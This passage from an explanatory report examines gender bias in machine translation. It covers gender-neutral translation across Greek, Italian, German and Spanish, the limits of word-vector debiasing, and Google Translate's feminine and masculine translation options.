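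Gender-neutral translation worked least often in Greek and Italian and better in German and Spanish. Each pair contains one language with three genders (Greek, German) and one with two (Italian, Spanish). Savoldi and colleagues suggest that German may benefit from its progress in inclusive language, and note that the models were weaker in Greek generally. Larger models and detailed instructions helped. The models tested date from 2024, so current ones may do better.

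The human reference translations use the neuter for people. In one sentence, all three German translators at some point translated "the Commissioner" as *das Kommissionsmitglied* ("the Commission member"), with the pronoun *es*. Greek translators wrote *ta syntaxiodotiména átoma* ("the retired individuals"), also neuter. But these expressions are neutral because of what the nouns mean. For "pensioners", German translators wrote *Menschen in Rente* and *Personen im Ruhestand*. *Mensch* is grammatically masculine, but like *Person* it can refer to anyone.

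This limits what word-vector debiasing can contribute. Evening out *Arzt* and *Ärztin* makes a translation system more likely to use either word, but a neutral translation often needs a different noun or a restructured sentence. Even three professionals who made the same sentences neutral produced identical German versions in only 9.3 percent of cases.

### What providers document

A brief search of academic papers, but not of providers' own documentation, found no report that a provider has debiased the word vectors of a translation system in use. Providers may have done so without a public record, since Murillo and colleagues point out that proprietary translation services disclose little about their architectures.

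The best-documented measure is Google's decision in 2018 to offer users a choice between feminine and masculine translations. According to *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2020), Google Translate gave both for some languages without gendered pronouns, but only when the user entered a single sentence. It still picked one gender for longer texts and whole documents. *Gender Issues in Machine Translation* describes a similar choice for translation from English, limited to single words and to French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, which all have two grammatical genders.

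The choice between feminine and masculine translations was not available for every language pair. In February 2020, Tomalin and colleagues entered the Turkish sentence *o bir doktor* and got both "She is a doctor" and "He is a doctor". The Finnish equivalent gave only "She is a doctor", and the Finnish sentence about a nurse gave only "He is a nurse". The researchers attribute this reversal of the usual stereotypes to earlier criticism, but both translations still assigned a gender that the Finnish pronoun *hän* leaves open.
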